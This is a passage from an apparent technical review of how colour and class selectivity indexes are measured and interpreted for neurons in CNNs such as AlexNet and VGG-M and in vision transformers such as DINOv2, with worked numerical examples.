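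The preferences of single neurons also don't show how a network groups colours. People divide the continuous range of hues into categories such as red and orange. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* tests whether a network does the same. The experimenters retrained an object-recognition network to classify colours several times, using different training colours each time, and looked at where the borders between colours fell. According to Flachot, who took part in the work, the borders were consistent and the categories between them correlated with the basic colour terms found across many languages. Fully saturated hues also differ in brightness, which could have produced the borders, so the experimenters varied the brightness to prevent the network from using it as a cue. The borders moved a little, but the categories remained.

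Networks that do a task better don't necessarily represent colour more like humans do. Flachot trained several networks to identify which of 1,600 surface colours a computer-generated object had under changing light. The simplest network was the least accurate, but the distances between colours in its layers were the closest to human judgements of similarity.

### Does colour matter less in deeper layers?

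Flachot's two studies of object recognition seem to contradict each other. *Processing of chromatic information* reports that neurons in AlexNet's higher layers respond less to colour on average than those in earlier layers. Three years later, Flachot and Gegenfurtner reported high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Both studies include AlexNet, so the choice of network can't explain the difference.

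The stimuli account for much of the difference between the 2018 and 2021 results. The 2018 study used coloured discs on a grey background, a standard kind of stimulus in neuroscience. Discs suit neurons in early layers, which respond to simple patterns, but a neuron that responds to dog faces will barely react to a disc of any colour. The 2021 study used recoloured patches that always contained a shape the neuron responds to.

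Whether colour appears to become more or less important with depth can also depend on whether the measure is absolute or relative. Flachot's thesis reports that in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the response to coloured discs rose remarkably relative to the response to grey ones, even though the overall response was much lower. The abstract of the 2018 study does not mention this. Suppose an early neuron has an activation of 10 for a coloured disc and 5 for a grey one, and a late neuron has activations of 1 and 0.2. Colour adds 5 to the early neuron's activation and only 0.8 to the late one's, but removing colour reduces the early neuron's activation by 50% and the late one's by 80%.

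| Study | Networks | Images | Measure | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafegas and colleagues | VGG-M | Averages of top-scoring patches | Share of neurons with a high angle index | Falls from 40% to about 20% |
| Engilberge and colleagues | AlexNet, VGG-19 | Whole photographs, in colour and grey | Share of neurons above a cut-off set for each layer | Below 15% in every layer, according to Flachot |
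| *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* | AlexNet | Coloured discs on grey | Average response to colour | Falls |
| Flachot and Gegenfurtner | AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 | Recoloured top-scoring patches | Change in activation with hue and chroma | High in the last convolutional layer |

The falling share in VGG-M is compatible with the 2021 result even if blurring played no part, because a share can fall while an average rises. For example, if 40 of 100 neurons in an early layer lose half their activation without colour and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 20%. If 20 of 100 neurons in a deeper layer lose 90% and the rest lose 10%, the average loss is 26%, although half as many neurons are strongly selective.

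According to Flachot, Engilberge and colleagues got low numbers because their test photographs showed objects with no characteristic colour, such as planes and sheep. The cut-off they used, which adjusts to the spread of scores in each layer, is at least as likely a cause.

On this evidence, the 2021 method is the most suitable for deep neurons, and its result held for three networks with 5, 13 and 16 convolutional layers. It would be wrong to conclude that colour fades out with depth. But *Joint representation of color and form* reports that AlexNet and VGG-19 differ greatly in how strongly each layer represents colour, so the trend may not be the same on every measure.

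### What inhibits a neuron

Rafegas and Vanrell place colour opponency in the early layers, but a search for top-scoring images cannot show that a neuron is opponent in the neuroscientific sense. An opponent cell is excited by one colour, such as red, and inhibited by another, such as green. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) point out in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* that the earlier work found neurons excited by two groups of images with roughly opposite hues. To call these neurons opponent, we would also need to know which images push their activation below a baseline.

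ReLU makes inhibition easy to miss. Suppose that green on its own gives one neuron a sum of 0 and another a sum of −20. ReLU turns both sums into an activation of 0, so green appears to have no effect on either neuron. The difference appears only when something else excites them. If a red patch gives each neuron a sum of 30, adding green next to it leaves the first at 30 but lowers the second to 10. The top-scoring patches of both neurons might show only red.

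Harris and colleagues measured tuning curves for space and colour and classified neurons by both excitation and inhibition, to find out whether a network's structure determines where opponent neurons appear. Other researchers had earlier made the second layer of a network very narrow, as a rough model of the limited connection between eye and brain, and found neurons with a centre and an opposing surround like those in the retina. Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks in nine settings, including a range of depths and second-layer widths.

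When the second layer was narrow, almost all its neurons became opponent for both space and colour, while those in the next layer became non-opponent. Networks without the narrow layer did not show this pattern. Shallow networks without a narrow layer learned a complicated, non-linear code for colour, while deep networks with a very narrow layer learned a simple code that contrasts the colour channels. The stage at which opponency appears therefore depends on the architecture as well as the photographs and the task. Flachot criticises the test for spatial opponency because it used only black-and-white gratings, which would not activate a neuron that responds only to the border between red and equally bright green.

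Colour preferences also vary with receptive field size. Flachot found many double-opponent neurons, which respond to contrasts between colours but hardly to a uniform colour, in AlexNet's first layer and the VGG networks' fourth layer, where the filters cover patches about 10 pixels wide. Neurons with smaller fields mostly preferred a single hue across the whole field, while those with larger fields had more complex preferences, with up to three hues in different parts of the field. Comparing networks by layer number can therefore mislead, because the fourth layer of one network may correspond to the first layer of another.

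### Sharing filters between colours

Researchers have also used colour indexes to decide how to change a network. A network trained mostly on red cars may fail to recognise a blue one. Making it ignore colour would solve this, but then it couldn't use colour to tell flowers apart. Lengyel and colleagues tried a compromise called colour equivariance, in which the network detects the same shape in several hues and records each hue separately.

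The method rotates a filter's weights around the grey axis of colour space. With three rotations of 120 degrees, each rotation moves the weights from one colour channel to the next. A pixel with weights of 5 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue becomes 0, 5 and 1 in the second copy, and 1, 0 and 5 in the third. A filter for red petals therefore also provides filters for green and blue petals, and training on any of these colours improves all three. The copies have separate feature maps, so the colour information remains available to later layers.

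The benefit of equivariance is clearest on an artificial task. The networks had to identify both the digit and the colour of handwritten numerals, and some combinations were rare in the training set. The equivariant network averaged 91.35% accuracy, compared with 71.59% for an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters. The difference was greatest for the rare combinations.

On photographs, the gains depended on the dataset and on how many of ResNet-18's four stages used the new filters. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original test images and averaged over hue shifts.

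| Network | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.79 | 13.41 | 69.71 | 54.72 |
| Equivariant in all stages | 68.18 | 33.33 | 66.85 | 56.90 |
| Equivariant in the first two stages | 68.38 | 33.32 | 70.02 | 62.26 |
| Ordinary, trained with random colour changes | 68.75 | 68.44 | 69.37 | 67.10 |
| Equivariant in all stages, trained with random colour changes | 74.17 | 73.86 | 65.57 | 64.52 |

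Random colour changes during training made networks much more robust to hue shifts than the new filters alone did. Combining the two worked best on flowers, but on ImageNet the fully equivariant networks did worse than ordinary ones on the original images. The equivariant networks had fewer channels to keep the number of parameters equal, which hurts when sharing filters between colours isn't useful.

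To explain the differences between datasets, Lengyel and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each one and averaged the 2018 colour index over all its neurons. Equivariance in late stages helped only on datasets with a high average. The index could therefore help to decide how many stages should share filters. However, they made the comparison after the experiments and for only a few datasets, so whether the index can predict the best design beforehand still needs to be tested.

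### A shortcut for colour

Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues tried to raise colour selectivity by adding a shortcut to VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. It feeds the output of the first block into the last block alongside the usual input, so that the late filters can combine complex shapes with colour information that is still close to the original pixels. The shortcut resembles connections in the brain that run from the thalamus to V4 and bypass the areas in between.

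Accuracy improved for all three networks on all four datasets. The gains ranged from 1 percentage point for DenseNet121 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, to 18 points for VGG16 on flowers, where accuracy rose from 25% to 43%. The shortcut increased the number of parameters by at most 2.5%, so the extra size probably doesn't explain the gains. But the datasets were small and the training deliberately left out common techniques for improving accuracy, so the gains might be smaller in a well-tuned network.

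It's less clear that the shortcut works by increasing colour selectivity. The modified networks had more filters in the lowest range of the colour index than the originals did. The evidence for colour comes from the ablation test, where removing the most colour-selective filters generally lowered accuracy more in the modified networks than in the originals, by up to 10 points. The shortcut therefore seems to make the network rely more on its selective filters without making them more common. It also passes on edges and fine textures, and Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues accept that better handling of these probably contributed.

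### Colour in a newer kind of network

In *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, Bianco (2025) extended the colour-against-grey comparison to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them instead of sliding filters across it. Here, a neuron is one entry in the feature vector, the list of numbers that represents an image in the network. Bianco compared DINOv2, a family of general-purpose networks trained on unlabelled images, with a convolutional ResNet-18 and with transformers trained using class labels or hashtags.

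The test images were handwritten digits in ten hues. For each neuron, Bianco took the 1,000 images that activated it most and divided its total activation for the grey versions by its total for the coloured ones. A low ratio means high selectivity, the reverse of the 2018 index. Bianco counted a neuron as colour selective if the ratio was below 0.25, which corresponds to a 2018 index above 0.75. This is far stricter than the cut-off in *Planckian Jitter*, which is 0.25 on the 2018 index.

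On this measure, 1.4% of the neurons in ResNet-18's feature layer were colour selective, compared with 9% to 12% in the DINOv2 networks and 16% to 37% in the other transformers. The ResNet-18 figure can't be compared with the 20% in VGG-M's deeper layers, because the images, formula and cut-off differ. The transformers in Bianco's study also had many neurons that preferred two ranges of hue, usually far apart on the colour circle, while all seven selective neurons in ResNet-18 preferred a single range.

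Bianco argues that these shares clearly correlate with performance on colour tasks. The two groups of transformers fit this pattern. A simple classifier identified 15 car colours with 72% to 79% accuracy when trained on features from the supervised transformers, and with 42% to 52% accuracy when trained on features from the DINOv2 networks. But ResNet-18 reached 55%, more than any version of DINOv2, with a far smaller share of colour-selective neurons.

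Bianco then changed DINOv2's features without retraining the network. The method replaces the activation of each neuron with a ratio above 0.90 with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the sign, and leaves the rest unchanged. For the largest DINOv2 network, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 60.3% on car colours and from 46.0% to 71.2% on the skin colours of cartoon faces. The change did not improve results for outlining skin or shadows in photographs, or for estimating the colour of the light in a scene.

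The method amplifies the neurons that the index classes as not colour selective, although Bianco describes it as a boost to colour selectivity. This happens because the feature vectors have a length of 1, so their entries lie between −1 and 1, and taking the square root makes them larger. In a vector with 1,536 entries, for example, a typical value of 0.026 becomes 0.16.

This may help because the non-selective group includes neurons that colour inhibits. A neuron with a total activation of 10 for coloured digits and 15 for grey ones has a ratio of 1.5, so it counts as non-selective even though its activation depends on colour. Alternatively, the square root could help a simple classifier by evening out large and small values, whatever the neurons respond to. Bianco's search for the best setting included taking the root of every entry, which did less well on the coloured digits. This suggests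 that grouping the neurons by index matters. Taking the root of an equally large random set of entries would be a more direct test.

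## How is a neuron's selectivity to a class calculated, and how does it change with depth?

Class selectivity indexes depend on a dataset's labels, because an experimenter can't remove the class from an image and measure the effect, as they can with colour. The two main indexes are the Rafegas class index, which counts the classes among the images that activate a neuron most, and CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity), which compares a neuron's average activation for one class with its average for all the others.

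### Counting classes among the top-scoring images

Rafegas and colleagues start with the patches that make up the neuron feature and look up the class label of the photograph behind each one. A class's share is the part of the total relative activation that comes from its patches:

share of class c = sum of relative activations for patches of class c / sum of relative activations for all patches

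They then add up the shares, starting with the largest, until the total reaches a chosen threshold. If this takes M classes and there are N patches, the index is

index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

A neuron whose patches all come from one class has an M of 1 and scores 1. If every patch comes from a different class and the threshold is 1, M equals N and the neuron scores 0.

Suppose a neuron has 100 patches. Sixty come from class A, with a mean relative activation of 0.90, and 25 come from class B, with a mean of 0.80. The remaining patches come from 15 other classes, one from each, and have a mean of 0.72. The three groups contribute 54, 20 and 10.8 to a total of 84.8, so class A has a share of 0.64, class B has 0.24, and each of the other classes has about 0.01. A threshold of 1 requires all 17 classes, so the index is (100 − 17) / 99 = 0.84. A threshold of 0.8 requires only classes A and B, so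 the index is (100 − 2) / 99 = 0.99.

The threshold is meant to exclude classes with very small shares, but Rafegas and colleagues set it to 1 when they analysed VGG-M. At that setting every class counts, however small its share, so the relative activations no longer matter and M is the number of different classes among the patches. Each extra class lowers the score by about 0.01. A neuron with no class preference would score slightly above 0, because 100 patches picked at random from 1,000 equally common classes would include about 95 classes, which gives a score of about 0.05.

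Simply counting the classes doesn't show how the patches are divided among them. One neuron might have 51 patches from ladybug photographs and one from each of 49 other classes, while another has two from each of 50 classes. Both have an M of 50 and score 0.51, although only the first responds mainly to one class. With a threshold of 0.5 and equal relative activations, the first would score 1 and the second 0.76. A lower threshold separates these two neurons, but it also raises the scores of unselective neurons, so scores at different thresholds aren't comparable.

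The score also depends on the number of patches. Four classes give a score of 0.97 among 100 patches but 0.67 among ten. Rafegas and colleagues used 100 patches for VGG-M, which avoids the problem, but scores for neurons with different numbers of patches are not directly comparable.

The score also depends on how narrow the dataset's classes are. ImageNet has well over a hundred classes of dog, most of them single breeds, but far fewer classes of flower. A neuron that responds to any dog's face might have patches from 40 breeds and score 0.61. The same neuron would score 1 if the dataset had a single class for dogs.

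### Comparing average activations

CCMAS uses every test image, including those that hardly excite the neuron. Morcos and colleagues first average a neuron's activation over all positions in its feature map, which gives one number per image. They then average these numbers over the images of each class. The class with the highest average is the neuron's preferred class, and the index is the contrast ratio from neuroscience:

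CCMAS = (preferred-class mean − mean of the rest) / (preferred-class mean + mean of the rest)

For example, the CIFAR-10 dataset contains small photographs in ten classes, including cats. If a neuron's mean activation is 6 for cats and 2 across the other nine classes, its CCMAS is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5.

Scores are easier to interpret as ratios. If the index is s, the preferred-class mean is (1 + s) / (1 − s) times the mean of the rest, so a score of 0.5 means three times as much activation and a score of 0.9 means 19 times as much. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, report network averages of 0.22 for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.35 both for a VGG16-like network trained on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. A neuron with a score of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest, and one with a score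 of 0.35 about twice as strongly. Most neurons in these networks must therefore have fairly mild preferences. (Leavitt and Morcos averaged within each layer before averaging across layers, so that the larger deep layers wouldn't dominate, and left out the output layer, which has to be class selective.)

CCMAS scores from different datasets are hard to compare because the index uses the highest of many class means, which can be high by chance. Suppose a neuron's activations are unrelated to class and have a standard deviation equal to their mean. On the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, its highest class mean would be nearly 1.5 times the average by chance, giving a score of about 0.19. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 1,000 test images each, the same neuron would score about 0.03. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the index would show how much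 of a score is due to chance.

The formula divides 0 by 0 for dead neurons, which don't respond at all. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator, which gives these neurons a score of 0. A low average score can therefore mean that many neurons respond equally to all classes or that many are dead.

Another weakness is that an average doesn't show how consistently a neuron responds. Leavitt and Morcos describe a hypothetical neuron that responds to ten cat images and to nothing else. It would score a perfect 1, even though it doesn't respond to 99% of the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

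### Mutual information

CCMAS gives low scores to neurons that carry information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues also repeated their tests of how much individual neurons matter with mutual information, which should highlight such neurons, and found broadly similar results. Mutual information is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the class of the image:

mutual information = uncertainty about the class before seeing the activation − uncertainty that remains afterwards

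Mutual information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With ten equally common classes, the initial uncertainty about the class is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If the activation always identifies the class, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 3.32 bits. The mutual information is 0 if the activation is unrelated to class.

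The table compares four hypothetical neurons. Each has exactly the same activation for every image of a given class.

| Activation for ten equally common classes | Preferred-class mean | Mean of the rest | CCMAS | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for one class, 0 for the others | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 for five classes, 0 for the others | 10 | 4.4 | 0.38 | 1 |
| A different level for each class, from 1 to 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 3.32 |
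| 5 for every class | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron that is active for one class has the highest CCMAS but gives little information on average, because nine times out of ten it is inactive, which rules out only one class. The neuron that is active for five classes halves the possibilities every time. The neuron with ten levels identifies every class but has the lowest CCMAS of the three, because its activation for the other classes is far from 0.

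Real activations vary within a class, so ten levels would overlap and the third neuron would carry much less than 3.32 bits. Unlike CCMAS, mutual information accounts for this variation. But it doesn't show which classes a neuron distinguishes, and it is harder to estimate. Activations are continuous, so a common method is to sort them into bins and count how often each class falls into each bin. With few images per class, chance differences between the bins are counted as information, so the estimate is too high.

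### Class selectivity by depth

Rafegas and colleagues found no class selectivity in the shallow layers of VGG-M. It first becomes noticeable in the third convolutional layer, where about 5% of the 512 neurons are fairly selective and a few score close to 1. The proportion of selective neurons then rises steadily with depth. In the fifth layer, more than half of the neurons score above 0.6, meaning that each neuron's 100 patches come from at most 40 classes. About 100 neurons in that layer (20%) respond to fewer than 20 classes.

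Rafegas and colleagues conclude that a network starts with basic detectors that most classes share, and that neurons become more specialised as they cover larger areas of the image. One exception in their results is a second-layer neuron that is highly selective for digital clocks. Its receptive field is only 27 pixels wide, so it probably detects something like the glowing bars that make up the digits, which few other classes contain. A neuron can therefore have a high class index because it detects a simple pattern that is typical of one class.

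Patch size explains some of the trend with depth. A patch 7 pixels wide can't show a ladybug, and the edges and colours it can show occur in photographs of every class. Even if the deeper layers did nothing except respond to larger patches, we would expect their top-scoring images to come from fewer classes. We can't separate the effect of patch size from that of additional processing using VGG-M alone, because both increase from layer to layer.

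Morcos and colleagues found that CCMAS also rises with depth in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They note that this agrees with earlier work in which a linear classifier could identify the class more easily from the activations of deeper layers. That classifier used all the neurons in a layer together, so deeper layers as a whole contain more accessible class information, as well as more selective neurons.

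In ResNet-50, selectivity doesn't rise uniformly with depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured CCMAS in ten copies of the network, each trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). ResNet-50 has four successive modules, each with several blocks of layers. Selectivity fell with depth within the first module, ended up about the same across all blocks in the second, and was higher in later blocks than in earlier ones within each of the last two.

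Ranadive and colleagues also tracked selectivity during training. It rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three modules it then dropped quickly over the next three to five epochs before levelling off, while in the last module it stayed high. Much of the difference between early and late layers therefore comes from the early layers losing selectivity they gained in the first epoch. Most studies measure only the finished network, which would suggest that selectivity had built up gradually from the first layers to the last.

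Part of the rise in CCMAS could also come from chance. Neurons in deeper layers tend to be silent for most images and strongly active for a few, which makes their class means less stable. In the ImageNet example above, a neuron with no class preference would score about 0.19 if its activations varied by as much as their mean, and about 0.41 if they varied by three times the mean. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the trend also appears on CIFAR-10, where each class has many more test images. But the size of the increase on ImageNet is uncertain without a comparison with shuffled labels.

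### The effect of batch normalisation

A neuron's selectivity also depends on how the network is trained. Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, between the filter and ReLU. During training, a network processes images in batches. For each neuron, batch normalisation takes the filter's sums across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another. This keeps the sums in a stable range and usually makes training faster and more reliable.

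Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and four without. Without it, a large share of the neurons had a high CCMAS, and some were dead. With it, CCMAS was substantially lower but mutual information was higher. Batch normalisation therefore seems to lead to fewer neurons that specialise in one class and more that carry information about several.

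Batch normalisation may lower selectivity because of how it affects ReLU's input. It subtracts the mean, so about half of a neuron's sums are positive unless the learned shift changes that proportion. ReLU lets only positive sums through, so the neuron is active for about half of the inputs. With ten equally common classes, it then can't be active for one class alone. At its most selective, it resembles the neuron in the table that is active for five classes, with a CCMAS of 0.38 and one bit of mutual information. Without batch normalisation, the sums can drift downwards until only one class produces positive values, or until none does and the neuron is dead. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the learned shift could undo the effect for some neurons.

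The result makes it risky to generalise from VGG-M, a 2014 network that doesn't use batch normalisation. More than half the neurons in its fifth layer have an index above 0.6, and that share may be higher than in a similar network with batch normalisation. The increase in selectivity with depth seems more robust, because Morcos and colleagues and Ranadive and colleagues found it in networks that do use batch normalisation.

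### Measurements in newer vision networks

Vision transformers can be used to test whether class selectivity rises with depth only because neurons respond to larger patches of the image. Their attention layers can combine information from the whole image from the first layer, so the patch a neuron responds to doesn't have to grow with depth. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) examined four transformers with the same 12-block structure but different training. One was trained on class labels, one on image captions (CLIP), and two on images alone (DINOv2 and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture). An automatic method labelled each neuron with whichever of 20,000 common English words best described its top-scoring images.

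In all four transformers, colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Objects, animals and plants started with a small share and came to dominate, although MAE kept more neurons for textures and materials than the others did. The number of different labels roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in the early layers. In the first layer of the transformer trained with class labels, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas in late layers a label usually appeared only once or twice. Neurons become more specific with depth even where the architecture doesn't require it, so growing receptive fields can't fully explain the trend in VGG-M.

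These labels don't measure how strong a preference is, however. Each neuron gets only one word, so a neuron for red mushrooms labelled "mushroom" counts as an organism neuron and not as a colour neuron. The disappearance of colour labels is therefore compatible with the colour sensitivity that other researchers have found in deep layers. Dorszewski and colleagues also kept only the neurons whose labels fitted better than average for their layer, between 300 and 350 of the 768 in each layer. The rest might have shown a different pattern.

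Applying CCMAS itself to a transformer requires changes to the formula. Many transformers use GELU in place of ReLU, and GELU lets slightly negative values through. If the preferred-class mean is 2 and the mean of the rest is −1, the original formula gives 3, which is far outside its range. *Feature contamination* (2024), which measures selectivity in two versions of CLIP, one a modified ResNet-50 and the other a transformer, uses absolute values in the denominator:

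selectivity = (preferred-class mean − mean of all classes) / (|preferred-class mean| + |mean of all classes|)

This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the score is always 1 when the preferred-class mean is positive and the overall mean is negative, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then equal. A neuron with means of 0.01 and −0.01 gets the same score as one with means of 10 and −10. In a control experiment, Leavitt and Morcos dealt with negative activations by subtracting each neuron's lowest activation, so that every value was at least 0. That avoids false scores of 1, but a single unusually low activation would raise all the others and reduce the score.

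The formula in *Feature contamination* also compares the preferred class with the mean of all classes, including the preferred one. With 1,000 classes this makes almost no difference. With ten classes, a neuron that is active for only one of them would score 0.82 instead of 1.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using the AUC to measure how well single entries in a transformer's feature vector separate broad categories of ImageNet photographs, such as cats or furniture. The AUC is the probability that a random photograph from the category has a higher value in that entry than a random photograph from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The paper compares DINOv2, which was trained without labels, with a transformer of the same architecture trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

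Training with labels increased the number of selective entries. For primates, 107 entries had an AUC above 0.70 in the classifier, compared with 30 in DINOv2. For cats, the classifier had 48 and DINOv2 had 26, and for dogs they had 8 and 0. The classifier had more such entries in all twelve categories except food, where neither network had any. But the best single entries were about equally selective, with AUCs of 0.81 in the classifier and 0.82 in DINOv2. A network can therefore develop some selectivity for object categories without labels, and classification training mainly makes it more common.

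Selectivity also changes with network size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. They ran the same images through two separately trained networks and looked for pairs of neurons, one from each network, that had closely matching activations and were each other's best match. They call these Rosetta Neurons. In larger networks, the Rosetta Neurons were more selective, while the other neurons grew in number but remained less selective.

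The Rosetta Neurons also became a smaller share of all neurons as networks grew, because their number increased roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with 15 times as many neurons has only about five times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls by two thirds. A network's average selectivity could therefore fall as it grows, even while its most selective neurons become more selective. Dravid and colleagues call a neuron selective if it responds to a single coherent concept, which need not be a class in a dataset, so their results can't be compared directly with scores on CCMAS or the Rafegas class index. Their results also concern network size, not depth.

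### Do high scores indicate a localist code?

Neurons with a high class index may fit a localist code, as Rafegas and colleagues speculate, but VGG-M's fifth layer has too few neurons to represent all 1,000 classes that way. A localist code needs at least one neuron per class, and the layer has 512, of which only about 100 respond to fewer than 20 classes. Even if each of those 100 were a perfect detector for one class, the layer would have to represent the other 900 or so classes in some other way.

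A high CCMAS is no better as evidence. According to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), the highest score of any hidden neuron in AlexNet is 0.94, which means that its mean activation for its preferred class is about 32 times its mean for the rest. Yet only 11 of the 100 images that activate it most belong to that class. This can happen because the other 999 classes contain so many images that a tiny fraction of them can fill most of the top 100, while the rest barely activate the neuron and keep the mean low.

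AlexNet's output layer has one unit for each class by design, so it shows how a localist code scores on the same measures. Its highest-scoring unit has a CCMAS of 0.991, and the 100 images that activate it most all come from the correct class. The contrast ratio compresses differences near the top of its range, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.991 is larger than it looks. At 0.991, the mean activation for the preferred class is about 220 times the mean for the other classes, compared with 32 times for the hidden neuron.

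Low scores don't reliably indicate a distributed code either. The neuron that responds to dogs of every breed gets a middling score on the Rafegas class index, although it might be an excellent dog detector. Rafegas and colleagues suggest that a neuron with a blurred neuron feature could be part of a distributed code, but blur can also come from changes in an object's position. A neuron whose patches all show a ladybug can therefore have a blurred neuron feature and a class index of 1.

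The effect of batch normalisation is another reason for caution. The same architecture can learn the same ten classes with many highly selective neurons or with few, depending on whether it is trained with batch normalisation. If high scores did indicate localist coding, the amount of it would depend on how the network is trained as well as on the classes it has to recognise. To establish that a neuron stands for a class, we would need to count its hits and false alarms to check that it responds to most images of that class and to few others, and switch it off to check that later layers depend on it.

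## How are indexes used to search, sort and label neurons?

A selectivity index helps researchers decide which neurons to examine, even if a high score doesn't prove that a neuron represents a class. VGG-M has 1,888 convolutional neurons, so viewing the 100 top-scoring image patches for each would mean looking through 188,800 patches. Sorting the neurons by an index first can narrow the set to a few dozen.

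### Ranking a layer and crossing two indexes

The simplest way to search is to rank the neurons in one layer by one index. Rafegas and colleagues arranged the neuron features of VGG-M's first layer in order of colour selectivity. If an index changes with depth, ranking within a layer works better than ranking the whole network. For example, more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer score above 0.6 on the Rafegas class index. In a ranking of the whole network, a class-selective neuron in the second layer would be hard to notice among those hundreds, but it would be near the top of a ranking of its own layer.

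Using a second index narrows the search. The table shows six hypothetical neurons, sorted by class index. The colour index is the angle index, which measures how far the colours of a neuron feature are from grey.

| Neuron | Neuron feature | Colour index | Class index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red mushroom cap on green | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| B | Black-and-white crossword grid | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| C | Round yellow shape | 0.62 | 0.70 |
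| D | Brown dog's face | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| E | Edge between orange and blue | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| F | Edge between black and white | 0.02 | 0.05 |

To find neurons for objects with a typical colour, we could look for scores above 0.6 on both indexes, which gives A and C. Raising the class cut-off to 0.9 leaves only A. Searching for a high class score and a low colour score gives B, which responds to a pattern typical of one class, whatever its colour. Searching for a low class score and a high colour score gives E, a basic colour detector that many classes share.

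Cut-offs can separate neurons that are almost the same. Neuron D's patches come from 40 classes, and four more would lower its score from 0.61 to 0.57, which is below the cut-off. A researcher who only wants examples can avoid this by looking at the top 20 neurons in the ranking. Counts, such as 20% of a layer being colour selective, require a cut-off and should be reported with it. Ties are a smaller problem for rankings. With 100 patches per neuron, the class index has only 100 possible values, so some of the 512 neurons in a layer must share a score.

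Combining two indexes can also show whether two properties tend to occur in the same neurons. In VGG-M's fifth layer, around 20% of neurons are colour selective and about 20% respond to fewer than 20 classes. If these properties were unrelated, about 4% of the layer, or 20 neurons, would have both. A much larger number would suggest that the network uses colour to recognise particular classes. Rafegas and colleagues show examples of neurons that score high on both indexes, but leave the relation between the indexes, such as which classes go with which colours, to future work.

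Such a count could be misleading, because both scores come from the same patches. If all of a neuron's patches show ladybugs, they probably have similar colours, and their average stays red. Patches from 50 classes are more likely to average to grey. The angle index could therefore be higher for class-selective neurons even if colour influenced their activations no more than it influenced those of other neurons. The colour-against-grey index would avoid this problem, since it measures each patch separately.

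### Neurons found in VGG-M

Rafegas and colleagues used their indexes to find several neurons they could name. One in the fourth layer responds to red mushrooms, and some in the fifth respond to dog faces. They were more surprised by how early some class-selective neurons appear. The second layer has one for digital clocks, and the third has one for cardoons, which are thistle-like plants with purple flower heads. A neuron for ladybugs appears in the fifth layer, still before the fully connected layers that combine the features into class scores.

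Like the digital-clock neuron, the cardoon neuron may detect only a simple pattern, in this case a tuft of purple bristles. Its name describes the photographs that excite it most, but a purple brush might excite it just as strongly.

One score isn't enough to name a neuron, as the dog-face neurons show. ImageNet splits dogs into breeds, so a neuron that responds only to dogs can get a middling class score. Rafegas and colleagues looked for what the neuron's classes have in common using WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns from general to specific. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so each has a chain of broader terms above it. For example, the terms above "beagle" include "hound", "dog" and "animal".

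Each neuron has two tag clouds, in which larger words mark more important labels. One contains only ImageNet's own classes, and the other adds broader terms. If a neuron's image patches come from dozens of dog breeds, "dog" can stand out in the second cloud even though no single breed stands out in the first.

The same idea can produce a label automatically. The share of a broader term is the sum of the class shares below it. Suppose a neuron has 40 classes and a class index of 0.61, and that 36 dog breeds have a combined share of 0.92, three other animals have 0.05, and teddy bears have 0.03. "Dog" then has a share of 0.92 and "animal" has 0.97. The label can be the most specific term with a share of at least, say, 0.9, which here is "dog". Choosing the term with the largest share would give every neuron the same useless label, because the term at the top of the hierarchy always has a share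 of 1. The cut-off has to be high because about 40% of ImageNet's classes are animals, so even a neuron with no preference would have a share of about 0.4 for "animal".

WordNet groups things by meaning, but neurons often respond to things that only look alike. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a neuron in AlexNet that responds to trade signs on a white background. The classes that depend on it most are ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A search through WordNet's broader terms for these classes would never find "lettering on white".

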